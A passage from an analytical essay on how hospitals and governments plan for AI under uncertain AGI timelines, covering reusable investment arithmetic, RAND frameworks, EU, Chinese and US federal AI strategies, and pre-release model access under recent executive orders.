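The path plan offers a different protection, which is to make part of the work reusable. Suppose the hospital spends an extra 40,000 so that 120,000 worth of its preparation, including test cases and the connection to patient records, will also serve the next product. Suppose too that this work would need redoing after five years anyway. The expected gain from the extra spending is

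120,000 × [1 − (1 − p)⁵] − 40,000

At a yearly replacement chance of 30%, paying for flexibility gains the hospital about 60,000, which turns the small loss in the table into a profit of about 51,000. At 5%, the hospital loses about 13,000 by paying for flexibility it probably won't use. With these figures, the extra spending is worthwhile when p is above about 8%.

The hospital could therefore combine the plans by starting with a problem it has now, as the tools view recommends, and paying for reusable parts as it solves that problem. Each reusable part then has at least one user from the first day, so the money is not entirely lost if better models never arrive.

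### RAND's framework

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole governments. Their 2026 RAND report advises planners to ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures rather than when AGI will arrive. Military planners already prepare this way for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely one is.

The framework separates actions worth taking on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. A government benefits from people who understand AI, the ability to test systems and track their progress, and forums where countries can coordinate, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a method nobody has tried yet. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it may arrive soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs is reasonable only if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state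 such assumptions openly, so that they know which policies to reconsider when the evidence changes.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, takes a similar position on national security. It recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping as many long-term options open as possible. It doesn't propose trying to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

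Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing too late for transformative AI would be worse than preparing too early. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, dangerous capabilities could spread without safeguards, and governments might regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for test facilities and skilled staff, but it can use them in the meantime.

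But money spent on a speculative future can't go to present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, restrict open-source development and hinder the use of AI for defence. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count abandoned inventions. The argument from unequal costs can also justify almost any amount of spending if the catastrophe is bad enough.

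Both arguments are sound, but they mostly concern different policies. The case for preparing relies on examples such as testing facilities, which are useful whatever happens, while the case against relies on regulation and on spending that has no other use. A government can accept both by building the facilities now and requiring stronger evidence before it restricts anyone. This doesn't settle harder cases such as a limit on training runs, which might be useless if the government waited for proof that it was necessary.

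Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to capability, so they think governments need access to new models before release and staff who can test them. Governments should also assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for this preparation, because being unprepared would be far worse than building a test facility too early.

Governments can wait for observed effects before spending money on labour policy, but they have to build the means of responding in advance, because it takes years to pass laws on unemployment insurance or to create places on retraining courses. If AI automated much cognitive work at once, there might also be few new jobs to retrain people for.

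Support for research, infrastructure and education would continue whatever the latest forecast, because stopping and restarting such programmes is expensive.

The report gives two examples of events that should make planners reconsider any strategy based on a late arrival: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Neither event looks remote, given the trends in time horizons and in Anthropic's use of AI for its own research. A hospital or ministry that reviews its AI strategy every three years could easily miss both. The report's indicators also became outdated quickly. In early 2026 it described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, which AI had nearly mastered by September.

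Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. The right threshold is difficult to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI has crossed it. Holding a meeting when a threshold is crossed is more practical than responding automatically. For example, a hospital might meet to decide whether to renew the contract for its specialised tool once a general-purpose model matches that tool on the hospital's own test cases.

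Sarma and colleagues state that the language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary drafting of the RAND report, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. Readers can judge the framework by its reasoning, but they should be more careful with its account of other people's research, because the report repeated the mistaken finding about experts that Grace had corrected ten years earlier. The report also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, although models from three of those organisations drafted the report itself.

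### The European Union's strategy

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) is mainly a plan for wider use of AI. It starts from the low share of EU businesses that used AI (13.5%) and commits about €1 billion to programmes in sectors such as healthcare, manufacturing and defence. In healthcare, new screening centres will test AI tools on local patients, and an expert network will write guidance on checking tools before and after hospitals adopt them.

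The strategy also promotes an "AI first policy". The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* web page defines this as considering AI as a possible solution whenever an organisation makes a strategic or policy decision, while weighing its benefits and risks. This reverses the order of the tools plan, which starts with the problem and leaves open whether the solution uses AI. For example, if a hospital's letters are late because two departments use different forms, agreeing on one form might work better than adopting AI.

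The Commission takes the path view of general AI. It thinks advances in memory, reasoning and autonomous behaviour are "paving the way towards" AGI, which it defines as AI that can perform any cognitive task humans can. It is launching a Frontier AI Initiative to speed up European work on advanced models, with competitions whose winners get free use of public supercomputers and make their models openly available. But the passage gives no date for AGI, and the healthcare programme would look much the same whether the Commission expected it in 2030 or 2060.

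*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, 2025), a RAND study, proposes a European report on preparing for AGI, ideally finished within six months because AGI may be near, and a special event to present it to the European Council. This recommendation is easy to accept under RAND's own framework because a report costs little and would still be useful if AGI came late, though acting on the report could cost far more.

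### China's AI Plus initiative

The Chinese State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers six fields, from science and industry to public governance, and projects that China will have fully entered a new stage of "smart society" by 2035.

The document never mentions AGI. Its targets assume that the government can spread AI through the economy on a timetable and that doing so will be worthwhile with or without a general system. Like the tools view, the document emphasizes using AI, but setting a national adoption target is very different from starting with a particular hospital's problem.

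The State Council's silence on AGI is not a prediction that it won't arrive. The council also supports research into new model designs and "multi-path technology exploration", which keeps several technical routes open. A companion plan for manufacturing, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, aims for deep use of three to five general-purpose models, as well as specialised models for every industry. China would therefore have existing work to build on, whichever type of system turned out better.

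The targets are hard to interpret because the State Council does not explain how to calculate penetration. Its examples of smart devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so sales of new phones could account for much of the progress toward the 70% target without changing how hospitals work.

### US guidance for federal agencies

The United States plans separately for ordinary government use of AI and for the most advanced AI. For ordinary use, the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires large agencies to publish AI strategies that list their most important current and planned uses, and it requires nearly all agencies to update an inventory of uses every year. They must also plan for data, infrastructure and staff skills, so the guidance includes much of what the path view recommends.

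The strictest rules apply to particular uses of AI, regardless of the model. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency must test the system and assess its likely effects before using it this way, unless the use is a small, temporary pilot approved by the agency's chief AI officer. The same general-purpose model can therefore be subject to these rules when it helps decide who gets a benefit but not when it summarises minutes. This approach assumes that the danger comes from how people use AI, which fits the tools view but works less well for a model that could do serious harm if it escaped the agency's control.

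Agencies still sort uses this way. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants is unlikely to need the extra scrutiny. That is debatable, because the AI's ranking can determine who gets an interview even when a person makes the final choice.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) is the closest thing in these strategies to the path view's flexible contract. It requires contract terms that make it affordable to change supplier, such as the right to move data and models elsewhere. Agencies that run their own evaluations must use test data they have chosen, and the supplier should not be able to see it. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before use, or that the supplier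 go back to the old one. Where practicable, agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system.

None of these terms requires a forecast of AGI. They would protect an agency if its supplier raised prices or fell behind. They have also lasted through a change of president. OMB (2024) told agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier so that they could always buy the best AI available, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the Trump administration's memos as largely a continuation of the earlier policy.

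Both OMB memos exclude national security systems, where the government has paid more attention to what the most advanced models can do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, whose tasks included prioritising the security of defence networks within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That month he also directed national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). A "super intelligence" order and an accord with industry followed in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

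This division resembles RAND's advice to base security measures on capability and to treat other policies differently. The June order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. Thirty days may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but it is very little time to repair the hospital networks and power stations that the ability threatens. A developer that declines to take part can release its model without notice.
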